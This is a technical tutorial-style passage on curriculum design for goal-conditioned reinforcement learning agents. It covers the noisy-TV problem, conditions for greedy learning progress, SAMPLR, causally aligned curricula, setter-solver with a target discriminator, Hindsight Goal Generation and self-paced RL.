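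The researchers then added a TV to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random. They tested two versions of the bonus, which differ in how they turn an image into the features that the network has to predict. The TV drastically slowed learning with both, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently after enough training. The researchers showed this in only one maze, which they built because they hadn't seen the problem in their game experiments.

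A perfectly regular process can attract the agent in the same way as real randomness, because it looks like noise if the prediction network is too small or the agent can't see the cause of an event. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe the mistake as confusing uncertainty that the agent can reduce by learning with uncertainty that it can't.

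The oldest response is to reward learning progress, meaning a fall in prediction error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to 1991, soon after the first curiosity bonuses. The error on the TV stays at 4 however long the agent watches, so the TV earns no reward, while a corridor where the error drops from 4 to 1 earns 3. This works if the algorithm averages enough observations to tell a real drop from chance, which takes a lot of data, as the coin-flip goal in the last section showed.

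Another proposed fix is to have the network predict inverse-dynamics features. These come from a second network, trained to infer which action the agent took between two successive observations. That task doesn't require representing a TV that flickers by itself. But if the agent holds the remote control, the picture depends on its actions, and the features can include the noise again. One of the two bonuses in the maze experiment used these features, and the TV slowed the agent trained with that bonus too.

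Visit counts avoid the problem when states repeat, because the agent eventually sees each of the 16 channels many times. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* reports that counting works reliably in small grid worlds but is infeasible in many larger environments, which have too many distinct states. A screen of static, for instance, never repeats exactly. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) instead trains its image features to be as similar as possible for neighbouring frames. Random pictures shown one after another on a TV should then have nearly the same features, which are easy to predict.

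These replies deal with noise, but they don't direct the agent toward the task. If the TV showed a long documentary series, the agent could learn from it for weeks, and a progress-based bonus would reward that. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also point out that measures such as learning progress are available only after the agent has done the learning, whereas a curriculum has to direct its effort beforehand.

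### When greedy learning progress is optimal

Learning progress is still the undirected score most clearly linked to the designer's objective J, the weighted success rate at the end of training. Pappalardo and colleagues worked out the conditions this link requires.

They treat a curriculum as a series of decisions, each of which gives the next unit of practice to one task. Write Δ(m→m′) for the expected change in the success rate on task m′ after one unit of practice on task m. A greedy rule picks the task that will itself improve most:

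m* = argmax Δ(m→m)

This choice maximises J under three conditions:

- All tasks have the same weight.
- Practice on one task has no immediate effect on the success rate of any other.
- Practice now doesn't change how much the agent can gain from later practice.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the greedy rule can still be right by luck when they fail. As an example of how it goes wrong, suppose that a unit of practice raises success at collecting saplings by 0.10, or success at mining stone by 0.04. The greedy rule picks saplings because the gain is larger.

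**Unequal weights.** If the designer gives saplings a weight of 0.2 and stone 0.8, the weighted gains are 0.02 and 0.032, so stone is the better choice. The corrected rule is

m* = argmax w(m) · Δ(m→m)

and a designer who knows the weights can apply it at no extra cost.

**Effects on other tasks.** Now let the weights be equal again, but suppose that practice on stone also adds 0.05 to success at mining coal and 0.03 to success at mining iron. Its total gain is 0.12, which beats 0.10. The rule has to add up the effects on every task:

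m* = argmax Σ Δ(m→m′), summed over all tasks m′

Some of the terms may be negative, because practice on one task can worsen performance on another. When all tasks share a single network, it is a strong assumption that practice on one has no effect on the others. Measuring these effects would require testing every task before and after each unit of practice.

**Effects on later learning.** Finally, suppose that practice affects only the practised task for now, but that the agent can't place a furnace until it has learned to mine stone. Stone practice yields 0.04 today and makes a later gain of 0.30 on the furnace possible. Sapling practice yields 0.10 and leads to nothing. If the future is otherwise the same, stone is worth 0.34. The rule becomes

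m* = argmax [ Δ(m→m) + F(m) ]

where F(m) is the progress that the agent can expect over all the remaining decisions if it practises m now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. With one decision left, F is zero and the greedy rule is right. It can lose most at the start of training, when the agent has the most left to unlock.

Without any of the three conditions, the best choice is

m* = argmax [ Σ w(m′) · Δ(m→m′) + F(m) ]

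with the future progress in F now weighted by importance as well. The greedy rule uses one term of this expression, and it doesn't even know that term. It estimates the next gain on a task from recent gains, which can mislead when a learning curve has just flattened or is about to rise.

### Why knowing the target is not enough

Weighting is the only one of the three corrections that takes few resources, but it makes no difference when the target is hard, even if the target is clear.

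Suppose the designer puts all the weight on placing a furnace, which the agent has never done. This task has a weight of 1 but no learning progress, so its score is 1 × 0 = 0. The agent may be improving quickly at mining stone, but that task and all the others have a weight of zero, so they also score zero.

In the Craftax implementation by Pappalardo and colleagues, the rule then falls back on choosing uniformly from all 256 goals to fill 60 of the 64 places in each round of training. The other four places are reserved for the target. Any particular prerequisite, such as a wooden pickaxe, therefore gets a place about once in four rounds, as often as an irrelevant goal does. The rule starts to favour the target only once the agent makes measurable progress on it. Under this rule, the agent never made measurable progress on two of the four targets in the experiment.

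The other scores from the last section do no better. Weighted learnability, w·p(1−p), is zero everywhere for the same reason. Weighted regret, w·(1−p), is 1 for the target and zero for everything else, so the agent would practise the target in every episode, and that also produced no success in Craftax. Giving the other goals small weights would break the tie, but the rule would then rank those goals by their own progress and send the agent back to the saplings.

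The success rate on a task with sparse reward may stay at zero until the agent learns some other task and then rise within a few rounds, so a flat learning curve may not be a reason to give up on the task. This contrasts with a result from Herrmann and Schmidhuber, who prove that, for an idealised learner that searches for ever shorter descriptions of its data, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. They confirmed the trend in three simple models of computation, not in reinforcement learning agents.

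The designer needs to estimate how practising with stone affects the agent's ability to place a furnace before the agent has ever placed one. The success rates recorded by then don't provide that estimate.

### Curricula that change the odds

A curriculum over goals doesn't change the environment, but many of the methods in the last section also choose the level. A level can contain facts that the agent can't observe and has to guess when it acts. A curriculum that picks levels by difficulty may change how often those facts are true, so the agent learns the wrong probabilities. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

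They demonstrate it with a game in which the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and eats either an apple or a banana in the last one. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and nothing in the level shows which. A correct apple gives a reward of 3 and a correct banana gives 10. At deployment the apple is correct 70% of the time, so the agent should eat the banana, which yields 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 on average, compared with 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 for the apple.

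Eating the apple gives a higher average reward than eating the banana once the apple is correct in more than 10/13 of the levels, or about 77%. If the curriculum raises the share of apple levels from 70% to 80%, the apple averages 2.4 in training and the banana 2.0. An agent that learns perfectly from these levels will eat the apple. At deployment, where the share is still 70%, it will average 2.1 instead of the 3.0 it would get from the banana.

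A curriculum that selects levels for high regret can change the proportion of apple to banana levels. While the agent prefers bananas, it has regret only on the apple levels, so the curriculum shows it more of those until it switches to apples. Then all the regret is on the banana levels, and the proportion shifts back. Jiang and colleagues saw these swings with a version of prioritised level replay, which performed worst of the three methods they compared. Choosing levels at random kept the correct proportion of apple to banana levels but included too few easy ones, and the average return levelled off at about 1.0.

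The best method let the curriculum choose the rooms but always drew the correct fruit at its true rate. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It works here because the fruit matters only at the end of the episode, so the agent gains nothing from practising on unusual mixtures of fruit.

That isn't true of a car that has to cope with ice. If ice is rare and the curriculum may only show it at its true rate, the car gets little practice on it. If the curriculum adds ice, the car may learn to crawl along dry roads. Jiang and colleagues' method, SAMPLR, separates the situations that the agent meets from the odds that it learns:

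1. The curriculum picks a track, perhaps a very icy one, and the car drives on it.
2. At each step, the algorithm works out how likely ice is on each part of the track, given the true rate and everything the agent has experienced so far in the episode.
3. A second simulator copies the exact position and speed of the car, redraws the ice according to those probabilities, and carries out the agent's chosen action.
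4. The agent learns from the reward and next state in the second simulator, while the car continues on the original track.

In the experiment, the share of icy tiles varied between tracks, following a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of about 6%. Suppose the car has crossed ten tiles and slipped on four. By Bayes' rule, the expected share of ice on that track rises to (1+4)/(16+10), or about 19%. The second simulator then uses a 19% chance of ice, even if the curriculum has chosen a track with 40% ice. The agent therefore learns to slow down only after it has slipped a few times.

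Jiang and colleagues trained each kind of agent ten times and tested it on Formula 1 tracks with invisible ice. A higher return means the car covered more of the track in less time.

| Icy tiles on the test tracks | Random tracks | Regret curriculum, uncorrected | Regret curriculum, ice at the true rate | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
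| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

On the true distribution, the uncorrected curriculum did clearly worse than either corrected one, though its difference from training on random tracks was within the noise. SAMPLR matched naive grounding on that distribution and did better on icier tracks. Its gains were statistically significant from 40% ice upwards, but no agent drove well at 60%.

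The uncorrected curriculum gave the agent too little practice on ice, because dry tracks offer higher returns and therefore more regret. Difficulty-driven practice could therefore leave an agent not cautious enough, even when its designer expects it to become too cautious.

SAMPLR needs a simulator that can return to an exact state and the true frequency of the hidden facts. That frequency is part of the target distribution, so the correction uses the kind of information that undirected methods leave out. The correction is unnecessary when the agent can find out the hidden fact before it has to act. Jiang and colleagues also note that changing the mix of goals doesn't cause this problem for a goal-conditioned agent, because the agent sees its goal. For example, practising "place a furnace" unusually often doesn't mislead the agent about how likely that goal is.

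### Easier tasks that teach the wrong rule

A curriculum can also simplify a level in a way that breaks the connection between what the agent sees and what it is rewarded for. *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) shows this with a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes to marked places.

At every step, a hidden variable determines whether pushing the box onto its goal would give a reward of +10 or −10. It would be −10 three quarters of the time. The box is yellow when the reward would be +10 and blue when it would be −10. All other steps give a reward of −0.1. In the target task, the agent should bring the box next to the goal, wait for the box to turn yellow, and push it onto the goal.

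A curriculum might try to make this easier by keeping the box permanently yellow, but the colour only shows the hidden variable and doesn't affect it. The expected reward for pushing the box is then ¼ × 10 + ¾ × (−10) = −5, so the agent learns never to push and keeps following that rule in the real game. Moving the box nearer to the goal also makes the task easier, but does no harm because the agent can still tell from the colour when to push.

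Li and colleagues give a test that separates the two changes. Draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it influences, and add a marker τ with arrows to everything that the practice task alters. The change is safe for an action X, taken in an observed state S, if

τ ⊥ Y | X, S

where Y stands for the rewards that X can affect. In words, once we know what the agent sees and does, it must make no difference to the expected rewards whether the level was altered. If the box is next to the goal, it doesn't matter how it got there. But if the box is yellow, it matters a great deal whether someone painted it. An algorithm can apply the test to one variable after another and find the largest set that is safe to change. The designer has to know which variables influence which, but not how strongly.

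Even when practice tasks are safe, training on one can erase what the agent learned from another. Li and colleagues construct a task with two decisions in which the best policy earns a reward of 0.95. Practising on one safe task teaches the agent the right first decision, and it then earns 0.55 in the target task. Practising on another teaches it the right second decision but overwrites the first, and its reward falls to 0.50. Alternating between the two doesn't help, because training on each erases what the agent learned from the other. Li and colleagues solve this by starting with the last decisions of the episode and working backwards, so that every new practice task still includes the decisions the agent has already learned. In Sokoban, the box starts next to the goal and is then placed gradually further away.

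Li and colleagues tested four curriculum methods on the Sokoban game and on a maze where the goal's colour is informative only after the agent has pressed a button. Three of the methods were undirected (ALP-GMM, Goal GAN and prioritised level replay), while the fourth, Currot, gradually moves practice towards a target distribution. When the methods could alter the colours, none of them trained a successful agent in either game. With the unsafe changes removed, all four succeeded and beat agents trained directly on the target. Moving practice towards the right tasks therefore didn't prevent Currot's agents from learning the wrong rule on the way.

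Li and colleagues designed both games to contain a hidden cause, so the results show that the failure is possible and severe but not how often it happens. Most designers won't have a complete causal diagram of their environment, but before a curriculum fixes or randomises a feature, they can still ask whether that feature gives the agent information about something it can't see in the real task.

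## Training a goal generator to propose the intended goals

Even when none of the practice tasks teaches the wrong rule, a designer wants to know how much time a known target saves. Measuring this requires two curricula that differ only in whether they use the target distribution. Racanière and colleagues made this comparison in 2019 with setter–solver, a method in which one neural network learns to propose practice goals for another. Some of their agents practised goals proposed for their difficulty and variety, while for others the goals also had to resemble the ones the designer wanted.

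This was one of the first direct tests of whether a target helps. Later researchers have replaced most of the method's parts, but the experiment is still worth knowing in detail because it compares the same method with and without the target, and because the result is clear in one environment and less clear in another.

### Solver, judge and setter

The method trains three networks at the same time.

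- The solver is the goal-conditioned agent that the designer wants to train. It gets one reward at the end of each episode, 1 if it achieved the goal and 0 if it didn't.
- The judge takes a goal and predicts the solver's current success rate on it.
- The setter generates the goals. Its inputs are a vector z of random numbers and a requested success rate f, and its output is a goal g = S(z, f).

Before each episode the algorithm draws f uniformly between 0 and 1, so the solver gets a mixture of easy, medium and hard goals. About one request in ten is for a goal that the solver achieves less than 10% of the time. The solver attempts the goal once, and the result R (0 or 1) becomes a training example for the judge, whose loss is

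L_judge = −E[ R · log p̂(g) + (1 − R) · log(1 − p̂(g)) ]

where p̂(g) is the predicted success rate. If the solver fails at a goal that the judge rated at 0.8, the loss is 1.61. If the judge had rated the goal at 0.2, the loss would be only 0.22.

The judge estimates success rates without extra episodes. It can learn from one attempt per goal, because an attempt at one goal also changes its predictions for similar goals. Its predictions are always slightly out of date, since the solver keeps improving. When Racanière and colleagues requested goals with success rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in a simple version of their task, the solver did a little better than requested each time, but the setter had clearly learned to produce goals of different difficulty.

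The setter is an invertible network. Each layer changes half of the numbers passing through it by amounts that depend on the other half, so every step can be undone exactly. The algorithm can therefore start from any goal, work back to the z that would have produced it, and compute how likely the setter is to propose that goal. Two of the setter's losses use this likelihood.

### Three losses that ignore the target

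The validity loss teaches the setter which goals are possible at all:

L_val = E[ −log p( S⁻¹(g + ξ, f) ) ]

Here g is a goal that the solver has achieved, ξ is a little noise to prevent overfitting, and p is the probability of drawing the resulting z. Lowering the loss applies hindsight relabelling to the goal generator, making it more likely to propose goals the solver has achieved, even if the solver was pursuing a different goal. For example, if the solver's goal was red beside blue and it ended up looking at green beside grey, the generator becomes more likely to propose green beside grey.

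The feasibility loss makes the difficulty of a proposal match the request:

L_feas = E[ ( J(S(z, f)) − σ⁻¹(f) )² ]

J is the judge's prediction in log-odds, and σ⁻¹(f) is the requested success rate on the same scale. A requested rate of 0.25 has log-odds of −1.10. If the judge predicts a success rate of 0.5 for the proposed goal, its log-odds are 0 and the loss is 1.21. The judge's weights stay fixed during this step because training could otherwise lower the loss by making the judge's predictions less accurate.

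The coverage loss spreads the proposals out:

L_cov = E[ log p( S(z, f) ) ]

This is the average log-probability of the setter's own proposals, which is high when the setter keeps producing the same few goals. Minimising it maximises the entropy of the proposals, a standard measure of variety.

Racanière and colleagues illustrate the three losses with a simple task in which the solver must walk to a given point in an L-shaped room. At first the setter proposed points outside the room. The validity loss moved the proposals inside, and they then spread as the solver improved, until they filled the room. None of the three losses contains information about which points the designer cares about.

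### Pulling proposals towards the target

The targeted version adds a fourth network, a discriminator D, which compares the setter's proposals with example goals drawn from the target distribution. It has the loss

L_disc = E_target[ D(g) ] − E_setter[ D(g) ]

and the setter gets the additional loss

L_des = β · E_setter[ D(g) ]

where β sets the strength of the pull. Training minimises both. The first loss is lowest when D is low on the target goals and high on the setter's proposals. The second then moves the proposals to where D is low, which is towards the target goals. The usual convention, as given in *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021), has the opposite sign, with D high on the real examples. Either works, but someone who takes one formula from each convention will push the setter away from the target.

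D is a Wasserstein discriminator, a type introduced in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017). An ordinary discriminator, which is a classifier, would be nearly useless at the start of training. The setter's early proposals are easy goals, and perhaps none of them resembles a target goal. The classifier can then separate the two groups perfectly and gives every proposal the same low score. A proposal slightly nearer to the target scores no better, so the scores give the setter no signal for improving its proposals.

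The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that the proposals would have to move to match the target distribution. Suppose goals are numbers between 0 and 1, with all the proposals at 0.1 and all the target goals at 0.9. The Wasserstein distance is then 0.8, and it falls to 0.6 if the proposals move to 0.3. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ordinary adversarial training roughly minimises, is log 2 (about 0.69) in both cases, because the proposals and targets don't overlap. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (2019), the main advantage of the Wasserstein distance is that it changes smoothly even when there is no overlap, so it still provides a useful gradient.

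To estimate the distance, the discriminator must have a limited slope, so that its output can't change by more than the distance between two goals. In the example, the best D is D(g) = −g, which gives L_disc = −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, the negative of the distance. This D slopes downwards from 0.1 to 0.9, so a proposal anywhere between them has a direction to move in. Without the limit, D could drop sharply at 0.5 and be flat everywhere else. Racanière and colleagues enforced the limit crudely by clipping every parameter of D to between −0.1 and 0.1. This bounds the slope, but not at exactly 1, so β has to be tuned by trial and error.

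The pull has to compete with the other losses. If we leave out validity and assume a perfectly flexible setter, the formulas imply that it proposes each goal with a probability proportional to

exp( −( J(g) − σ⁻¹(f) )² − β · D(g) )

If the judge rates two goals as equally hard and one has a D that is lower by 0.2, then with β = 5 the setter proposes that one e¹, or about 2.7, times as often. But if the solver achieves a goal right beside the target only 1% of the time and the requested success rate is 0.5, the first term alone multiplies that goal's probability by e⁻²¹, less than one in a billion, and no realistic pull toward the target makes up for that. The target therefore mostly affects which goals the setter proposes among those with about the requested difficulty.

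In this method, relevance simply means closeness to the target in the space of goals. Ren, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*, give a condition under which closeness is a sound guide. Let V be the agent's expected return, and suppose that V never differs between two goals by more than L times the distance between them. Then

V(target) ≥ V(practice) − L · W(practice, target)

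where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of goals. An agent that does well on practice goals close to the target must then do fairly well on the target too. But the condition fails at a wall. Two points on either side of it are close together, and an agent may reach one every time and the other never.

### A room of colours and a grid of objects

The main test uses a simulated L-shaped room with furniture and coloured, pillow-like objects, which the algorithm rearranges for every episode. The solver sees the room through a camera and has about 45 possible actions for walking, looking, grabbing objects and turning them. In the harder version of the task, its goal is a pair of colours. It succeeds if the average colour of a small patch just left of the centre of its view matches the first colour and that of a patch just right of the centre matches the second. It has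 500 steps and gets no reward for matching only one colour. Some pairs require moving objects. Racanière and colleagues describe agents that fetched a yellow object, held it against a blue one and looked between the two to find a green.

Each colour consists of three numbers between 0 and 1 (red, green and blue), so a pair is a point in [0,1]⁶. A match means a distance of at most 0.1. The target distribution consisted of pairs made from 12 colours: the three primary colours, the three secondary colours, and a muted version of each, with every component moved by 0.3 towards the middle. Pure red (1, 0, 0), for example, becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0.3).

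This target covers about 0.08% of the goal space, so a generator that proposed colour pairs uniformly would land on it about once in 1,250 episodes. The colours that match a given one fill a ball with a radius of 0.1 and a volume of (4/3)π × 0.1³, or about 0.0042. The goals that match a given pair therefore fill 0.0042², or about 0.0000175, of the goal space, and the 12 × 12 = 144 ordered pairs together cover at most 0.25%. The figure drops to about 0.08% because the six pure colours are at corners of the colour cube, and seven eighths of the ball around each one is outside the cube.

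The second environment, grid-world alchemy, is a 9 × 9 grid with four objects, each with two colours. The solver picks up an object by walking over it and can't put it down. When it picks up another, the two combine into a new object, and each colour component of the new object is the larger of the two originals. Components of 0.2 and 0.6, for instance, combine to 0.6. The goal is an object with particular colours. The target distribution consisted of the tasks that Racanière and colleagues considered the hardest, which require combining exactly half the objects in the grid.

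The possible goals change with the colours in every episode, so the setter has to infer from an image of the grid which goals the solver could achieve before proposing one.

### What the target added

Racanière and colleagues trained solvers in three ways in each environment and tested all of them on the target goals.

| Practice goals | Colour pairs | Alchemy |
|---|---|---|
| Target goals only | No learning | Learned earliest, then fell behind the targeted setter |
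| Untargeted setter | Learned the target goals slowly | A little behind the targeted setter |
| Targeted setter | Learned them much faster | Reached mastery first |

In the colour room, the solver that practised only target goals almost never achieved one by accident, so it had nothing to learn from. The solver eventually learned these goals with the untargeted setter, but it learned them much sooner with the targeted one and kept its advantage. The evidence that the advantage lasted comes from a separate set of runs with a weaker pull (β = 1), because a server fault ended some of the main runs at about two billion steps.

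Racanière and colleagues also tested the solvers on random colour pairs, and found that the targeted setter's speed didn't come with worse performance there. They suggest that the pull towards the target colours helped the setter expand its proposals in a useful direction. The choice of target probably made this easier. The 12 colours surround the middle of the colour cube, so a pull towards all of them stretches the proposals outwards in many directions. Targeting only pairs of reds might well worsen performance on greens, but the experiment didn't test such a narrow target.

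The ranking is different in Alchemy, and Racanière and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is that the solver could already do some of the target tasks early in training. There are only six ways to choose two objects out of four, so a solver that picks up two at random makes the requested pair about one time in six. It doesn't need a curriculum to find a reward that frequent. The second is that the target is a large part of what a solver can make. The six pairs are 40% of the 15 possible combinations (four single objects, six pairs, four triples and one of all four). Even an untargeted setter that had learned to propose valid goals would propose many pairs, so there was little for the pull toward the target to correct.

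The other reason target-only practice led early in alchemy is that valid example goals contain information about each episode. The designer gave this information to the solver that practised only target goals, whereas the setter had to learn it from images. Once the setter had done so, the solver learned faster from the setter's mixture of difficulties than from target goals alone.

The results in both environments agree with the calculation of how long an agent waits for its first success. A curriculum is essential when the agent never achieves the target by accident, and a target adds most when the intended goals are a small part of what the agent could learn. But there were only three runs per condition, and the pull was tuned separately for each environment (β = 5 for colour pairs and 1.5 for alchemy). The gap in the colour room is large enough to believe despite this, but the small gap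 between the two setters in alchemy is not strong evidence that either is better. Racanière and colleagues also don't report how much a badly chosen β would hurt performance, which matters to a designer who can train only once.

### Which of the losses were needed

Comparing a targeted setter with an untargeted one is not very informative if the untargeted one is weak, so it matters whether the other three losses were effective. Racanière and colleagues tested this by removing them in different combinations.

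With single colours as goals, several subsets of the losses were enough. With colour pairs, where fewer goals are possible, removing any of the three losses made the solver substantially worse. In alchemy, the solver needed validity and coverage, while feasibility only made the results more consistent. This fits with the high rate of accidental success there, since a solver that can already achieve a fair share of the valid goals has less need for goals graded by difficulty.

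The failures were the kind the formulas predict. With only the coverage loss, the proposals spread over nearly the whole space of colour pairs, and most were impossible. Without the coverage loss, the proposals were less varied early on and became even less varied later.

Racanière and colleagues also tested the setter without an image of the environment, in alchemy and in a version of the colour room that recolours everything in two random colours each episode, so the possible goals in one episode have almost nothing in common with those in the next. The setter without the image still trained better solvers than random goals did, though in alchemy those solvers usually reached a peak and then got worse. Adding the image improved the results further, and in alchemy it brought them close to the results of training on goals sampled from the true set of possible tasks.

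Getting the setter and judge to use the image took a lot of adjustment. In the recoloured room, the setter did better with a picture shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels than with the full one, because the tiny picture shows little except the two colours that matter. Shrinking the picture this way requires knowing in advance what matters. The researchers also multiplied the judge's visual input by a millionth or less, probably so that the judge could first learn from the goals alone.

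In versions of alchemy with more objects and colours, the setter never learned to propose feasible goals reliably from images. This is the method's most serious limit. Designers who need a curriculum usually have a complicated environment, where the goal generator may face a learning problem as hard as the agent's own. The target discriminator can't help, because it indicates only what the intended goals look like, not which goals are possible in the current episode.

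### Goal GAN as a rival

Racanière and colleagues compared their untargeted setter with Goal GAN, which trains its generator on goals that the agent sometimes achieves and sometimes fails. Neither method used a target, so the comparison measures only how well each finds goals of suitable difficulty.

Goal GAN and setter–solver did about equally well on a task of walking to a given point, although Goal GAN's results varied more. Setter–solver did better on both colour-finding tasks, where Goal GAN tended to propose goals that were too easy. The researchers think this happened because nearly all colour goals are impossible, so Goal GAN's discriminator used most of its capacity to tell possible goals from impossible ones and had little left for judging difficulty. In setter–solver, the validity loss deals with impossible goals, and the judge only has to estimate success rates. Goal GAN also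 needed more memory and computing time for the same number of steps, partly because it runs each goal several times to label it.

Racanière and colleagues, who proposed a rival method, tested their own implementation of Goal GAN. To make it work with their solver, they trained the generator and the agent simultaneously instead of in turns, as in the original, and they simplified the store of earlier goals. They tuned its settings and also tried giving it their own invertible generator, which kept collapsing onto a few goals.

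Romac, Portelas and colleagues (2021) ran an independent test of setter–solver and Goal GAN in *TeachMyAgent*. They wrote their own implementation of setter–solver, reused an existing one of Goal GAN, and tried about 70 combinations of settings for each. They then trained simulated walkers on tracks with stumps of varying height and spacing, under five kinds of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of 100 test tracks that the walkers mastered after 20 million steps, averaged over 32 runs (128 in the last row). "Easy start" means that a person gave Goal GAN an initial set of easy tracks.

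| Difficulty | Random tracks | Goal GAN | Goal GAN, easy start | Setter–solver | ALP-GMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most tracks impossible | 18.0 | 12.7 | 39.7 | 25.3 | 43.5 |
| Most tracks trivial | 18.0 | 38.4 | 45.6 | 35.5 | 43.0 |
| Agent loses all its learning twice | 27.8 | 9.3 | 23.4 | 33.9 | 41.6 |
| Easy and hard tracks scattered | 30.3 | 34.7 | 41.2 | 31.6 | 44.2 |
| Different bodies and learning algorithms | 22.3 | 16.2 | 27.5 | 25.4 | 31.3 |

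Without an easy start, setter–solver beat Goal GAN in three of the five rows, including the one where most tracks were impossible, which is closest to the colour room. With an easy start, Goal GAN beat setter–solver in four. ALP-GMM, which practises where learning progress is high, is far simpler than setter–solver and beat it in every row. Three of the four people who made the benchmark had also developed ALP-GMM. The benchmark's tracks varied in only two dimensions, which gives a neural goal generator little chance to be useful, but setter–solver did no better than random practice in a harder environment with six dimensions.

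Romac and colleagues left the target discriminator out of the benchmark, so its 32 runs per condition test only the untargeted method, and the targeting result still depends on the original three runs. They reasoned that the discriminator speeds up learning without changing the final result much, and that only one of their set-ups had a known target. The code that Racanière and colleagues had released also did not include the discriminator.

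### A second test from 2019

Better support for targeting comes from a different method, which Ren and colleagues published earlier in 2019. Hindsight Goal Generation has no goal-generating network. It takes practice goals only from states that the agent has already reached, so there is no need to learn which goals are possible. The algorithm samples 50 or 100 goals from the target distribution and matches each one with a different past episode. From that episode it picks the state s with the lowest value of

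distance(s, target goal) − V(s) / L

where V(s) is the agent's expected return when s is its goal. Since the agent gets −1 for every step before it succeeds, V is negative and a low V means a slow or unreliable agent. The formula comes from the bound above, and the matching also takes account of how similar the starting positions are.

For example, let L be 100 per metre. A box has been at spot A, 10 cm from the target goal, where V is −30, and at spot B, 25 cm from it, where V is −5. Spot A scores 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40 and spot B scores 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, so the agent practises on B, which has the lower score. Once the agent has improved enough for V at A to reach −5, A scores 0.15 and the agent practises on A instead. The practice goals move towards the target about as fast as the agent improves.

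Ren and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks with a simulated robot arm or hand. They had changed the tasks to place the goals far from the starting positions, which is where a target should help most. The method clearly outperformed plain hindsight relabelling on four tasks and matched it on the other four, which were either too easy or too hard to show a difference.

Their most useful comparison is with an oracle version of a difficulty-driven curriculum. Instead of training a generator, as Goal GAN does, they sampled uniformly from the goals whose success rate really was in the intermediate range. The targeted method still learned substantially faster, so the undirected curriculum didn't lose because of a generator that was bad at finding medium-difficulty goals. The experiment covers only one task, though, and the two curricula differ in more than their use of a target.

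The same paper tests a task where straight-line distance is a poor guide because a fixed wall stands between the box and its goals. Measuring distance along a path around the wall made learning much more efficient, but the researchers had to build this measure by hand for that particular table. *Complex Robotic Manipulation via Graph-Based Hindsight Goal Generation* (2020) developed the method further with graphs.

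### What later work kept

The judge is the part of setter–solver that has lasted longest. *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* also trains a network to predict success from past attempts, and it keeps the idea that a curriculum should model which goals are valid. It drops the invertible setter, on the grounds that such networks are too limited to represent goal spaces with sharp breaks, such as a maze with walls. It instead uses a set of candidate goals, called particles, and moves them towards regions where the predicted success rate is intermediate and away from each other. Keeping them apart serves the same purpose as the coverage loss. A simple classifier draws a boundary around the states that the agent has reached and keeps the particles inside it. The method assumes that the designer has no target distribution, so it builds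 only on the undirected part of setter–solver.

*Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also uses the Wasserstein distance, but without a goal generator. It keeps the agent's goal fixed and guides exploration within the episode using the distance to that goal. Like the setter's discriminator, this works before the agent has ever reached the goal. Interpolation methods use the target distribution directly, without a discriminator, and move the practice goals towards it in controlled steps.

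## Shifting practice gradually from easy tasks to the intended ones

Setter–solver pulls practice towards the target with the same strength throughout training, but this has little effect while the target is still too hard. Interpolation methods start with tasks the agent can do and move the whole practice distribution to the target at a pace that depends on the agent's performance. Their designers must decide how far practice may move at once, which requires a way to measure the distance between two sets of tasks.

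### Self-paced reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, a 2010 method called self-paced learning trained a model only on the examples it already predicted well, then gradually tolerated larger errors until all the examples were in use. Klink, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to an agent's tasks. A task is a list of numbers c, such as the position and width of a gate. Let μ be the target distribution, q the practice distribution, and R(c) the agent's expected return on task c. Each update chooses a new q to

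maximise E_q[ R(c) ] − α · KL(q ‖ μ), subject to KL(q ‖ q_old) ≤ ε

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q(c)/μ(c)) over tasks c drawn from q. It is zero when q and μ are identical and grows as they become more different.

The number α sets the balance between easy tasks and intended ones. Without the step limit, the solution is q(c) ∝ μ(c) · exp(R(c)/α). Suppose the agent's returns are 5 and 2 on two tasks that are equally common in the target distribution μ. With α = 1, the agent practises the easier task about 20 (e³) times as often. With α = 3, the ratio is 2.7, and as α grows further, q approaches μ.

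At first the researchers raised α on a schedule with two hand-tuned settings. They then found a version that needs only a minimum performance level δ:

minimise KL(q ‖ μ), subject to E_q[ R(c) ] ≥ δ and KL(q ‖ q_old) ≤ ε

The practice distribution moves as close to the target as possible while keeping the agent's average return at δ or above. If the average falls below δ, the distribution stays the same until the agent recovers. Final rewards were about the same as with the schedule, but the agent often improved faster.

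The step limit ε is there because R(c) comes from a value network, whose predictions are unreliable for tasks that the agent hasn't practised recently. Without a limit, the algorithm could jump to a group of tasks that the network wrongly rates as easy.

Suppose the tasks differ in a single number, such as the height of an obstacle on some scale. Practice starts at N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target is N(4,1). The KL divergence between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 is half the squared difference of their means. With ε = 0.125, the mean can move by at most 0.5 per update, because 0.5²/2 = 0.125, so reaching the target takes at least eight updates. A single jump would have a divergence of 4²/2 = 8, or 64 times the limit. The shift can take more than eight updates because it pauses whenever the agent's average return is too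 low.

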